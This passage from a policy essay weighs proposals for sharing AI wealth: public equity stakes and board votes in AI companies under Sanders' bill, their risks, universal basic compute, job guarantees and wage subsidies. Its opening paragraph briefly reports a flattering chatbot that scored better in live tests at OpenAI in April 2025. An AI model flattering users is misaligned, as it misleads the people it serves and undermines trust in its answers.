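Votes could also deal with faults that buyers can't see. Directors can ask for test results that customers don't receive, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that owners can act before harm occurs, whereas regulators often act afterwards. Suppose a chatbot that flatters people does better in live tests, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. Public directors could insist that the company not release a model that fails a flattery test, and that it tie managers' bonuses to what users think six months later. They could also make the company spend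 more on checking whether its models do what they appear to do. The money might not solve that problem, but customers have little reason to demand the research.

Under Sanders' bill, the commission would appoint as many directors as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so at the expense of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

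Half the votes are enough to block a decision that needs a majority, but not to pass one. On a board of ten, five public directors could stop the release of a model, but they would need a sixth vote to double the testing budget. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), a Senate candidate's plan, would go further by letting the public elect or appoint a majority of directors. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the public to have a voice without control. They compare this arrangement with German law, which reserves some board seats for workers' representatives.

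A clause in the bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave in the market. This could stop it from making all the developers delay risky models together, which may be the best use of those votes, since a developer that delays alone may lose customers to its rivals. Sanders has said that the public must be able to slow AI down, so the clause may weaken one of his own aims. American Action Forum worries instead that nobody could enforce the clause when all the public directors have the same goals.

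Voters would also be far from the model's training. They elect members of Congress, whose leaders suggest commissioners. The commissioners appoint directors, who supervise the managers of the people who train the model. A patient's wish for clearer medical letters could get lost along the way, as it could between her hospital and the developer. Boards rarely discuss how a model words its answers. Votes are better suited to a few large decisions, such as who runs the company or whether to release a model, while sales are better suited to conveying millions of small preferences.

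Giving the shares directly to individuals would shorten this route, but most of the votes would go unused. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that this approach would lose many of the governance benefits, because most small shareholders are passive.

### What public ownership could cost

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes. The critics mostly fear political interference. The American Action Forum expects suppliers to compete on their relationship with the White House instead of on their products. It also expects developers to use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep new rivals out. The limits on dismissing commissioners offer some protection, if the courts uphold them. But a president who gained control of the commission would have half the votes in every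 large American AI company, which would be dangerous if that president wanted to ignore an election.

The government would also profit from companies it has to regulate. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues the government could not stay neutral. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, the fund would lose $700 billion at June prices and everyone's annual payment would fall by about $100, so some voters would oppose the rule. A 50 per cent tax on profits would create much the same conflict, though a general consumption tax would create much less of one.

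Reason objects that directors who put other goals above profit would make the fund fail. That seems too strong. A decision that cost all the companies 1 per cent of their value would reduce the annual payment by about $10 a person. Many people might gladly pay that for more honest AI, though they might be less willing to accept a series of decisions that cost the companies half their value.

The effect on investment is a bigger problem. Suppose the Treasury owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company wants to sell $10 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre. It must also give the Treasury new shares worth $10 billion. The existing owners give up $20 billion of the company, so they gain only if the data centre is worth more than twice what it costs. The company could borrow or reinvest its profits instead, but a young company may have no profits and struggle to borrow.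 Under the cash-flow tax described earlier, by contrast, the government would pay half the cost of an investment before taking half the proceeds.

Existing shareholders would lose half of what they own. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits claiming that a tax paid in shares is an unconstitutional taking of private property. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay market value, $7 trillion, for a stake it had expected to get for free. Windfall Trust adds that investors might leave in advance, because a government that has taken shares once might do so again. DeHaven notes that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

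In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim to the wealth it creates. There is a small precedent for paying such a claim in shares. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave people a 23 per cent stake in Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had used their photographs. But that settled a particular lawsuit, and Sanders' argument fits chip makers such as Nvidia less well, because they did not train their products on anyone's books.

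A lower rate would ease most of these problems. A 10 per cent stake would be worth $1.4 trillion at June prices and pay about $200 a person. It would give the public a voice and access to information, but no veto.

### Computing power instead of money

On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a basic income. Everyone would get a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to cancer research.

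Most people who needed money for rent would sell their slice, and the price would depend on how the law defined a slice. A fixed number of tokens would do the same work every year but become very cheap as AI improved. If their price fell by 96 per cent, as in the earlier example with a fixed stock of hardware, a slice that once sold for $1,000 a month would sell for $40. A fixed fraction of the country's chips would hold its value better, because the chips would still be scarce. It would also be a form of basic capital.

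A better argument for computing power is that people may need capable AI as well as an income. The Decoder reports that OpenAI compares access to AI with literacy and electricity. OpenAI is also backing research into a "Right to AI", according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. A tenant whose landlord uses AI to prepare an eviction could use her own to contest it, and a patient could have AI check an insurer's reasons for refusing treatment. They could buy this help with a basic income only if a developer offered it at a price they could afford, whereas an allowance of computing power would entitle them to it.

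She would find it harder to earn a living with her allowance. If everyone has the same AI, anyone can sell the tax advice it writes, and competition will push the price down to roughly the cost of the computing. She would earn about as much by selling the allowance itself. People could do better if they also had land or loyal customers, which an allowance doesn't provide.

The developer would still set the terms, and could forbid certain uses or withdraw a model that people relied on, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A right to run any model on publicly owned computers would avoid much of this, at least while good models were free to download.

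### Keeping people in work

A job guarantee would offer paid work to everyone who wants it. The Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began trying this in 2020 for long-term unemployed people. Kasy and Lehner found that participants had more income and security, and also more social contact and more structured days.

At $60,000 a year, a guaranteed job costs five times as much as a basic income of $12,000, but the value of the work offsets some of that. If a carer provides services worth $45,000, the net cost is $15,000, only $3,000 more than the basic income, and she is much better off. If a machine could do the same work just as well for $5,000, the net cost rises to $55,000, and she spends her week on work she hardly needs to do. The guarantee therefore makes most sense for work that people want a person to do. It also leaves out anyone who can't work.

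A wage subsidy would pay employers to keep people in ordinary jobs. To save the job of a claims handler who earns $60,000, the subsidy has to cover the difference between her pay and the cost of AI. A subsidy of $1,000 is enough if AI costs $59,000, but it has to rise to $55,000 once AI costs $5,000. A wage subsidy would therefore help most in the early period, when AI is only slightly cheaper than people and saves too little to fund a basic income.

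Even a cheap subsidy can be wasteful, because employers also claim it for staff they would have kept. If an insurer receives $1,000 for each of its 100 claims handlers but would have dismissed only five without the subsidy, each job saved costs $20,000. People without jobs get nothing from the subsidy. Growiec and colleagues find that a labour subsidy would reduce inequality less than a basic income with the same funding.

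Narrower subsidies cost less but depend on correctly identifying the cause of the problem. Windfall Trust reports that Dean Ball and Anton Leicht suggest wage subsidies to help junior workers gain experience. It also describes research by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which remote work explains the fall in junior hiring much better than AI does. Other studies still find that AI has an effect, including in jobs that people can't do from home.

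Governments could also require companies to use people for certain tasks, which would move the cost from taxpayers to customers. New Jersey, for example, still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, so filling stations need attendants. A similar law could require a person to review every insurance claim that AI rejects. If an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and rejects a tenth of them, reviews of half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or work for about three people. Paying them $60,000 each would add $1.80 to the average cost of a claim. Reviewing all the claims would employ about 30 people and add $18.

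The narrower rule would save few jobs, but it would give policyholders someone who could overrule the machine. That person would need enough time and authority to disagree, since a reviewer with 30 seconds for each file would approve nearly everything.

These rules could also give people back some of the bargaining power they lose as workers. If a claim, a tax demand or a military order needs a person's signature, the people who sign can refuse, and a strike would again stop the work. Their power would depend on a law, just as a basic income does, and companies with foreign rivals would press the government to repeal that law. But the people who sign could still strike until it was repealed.
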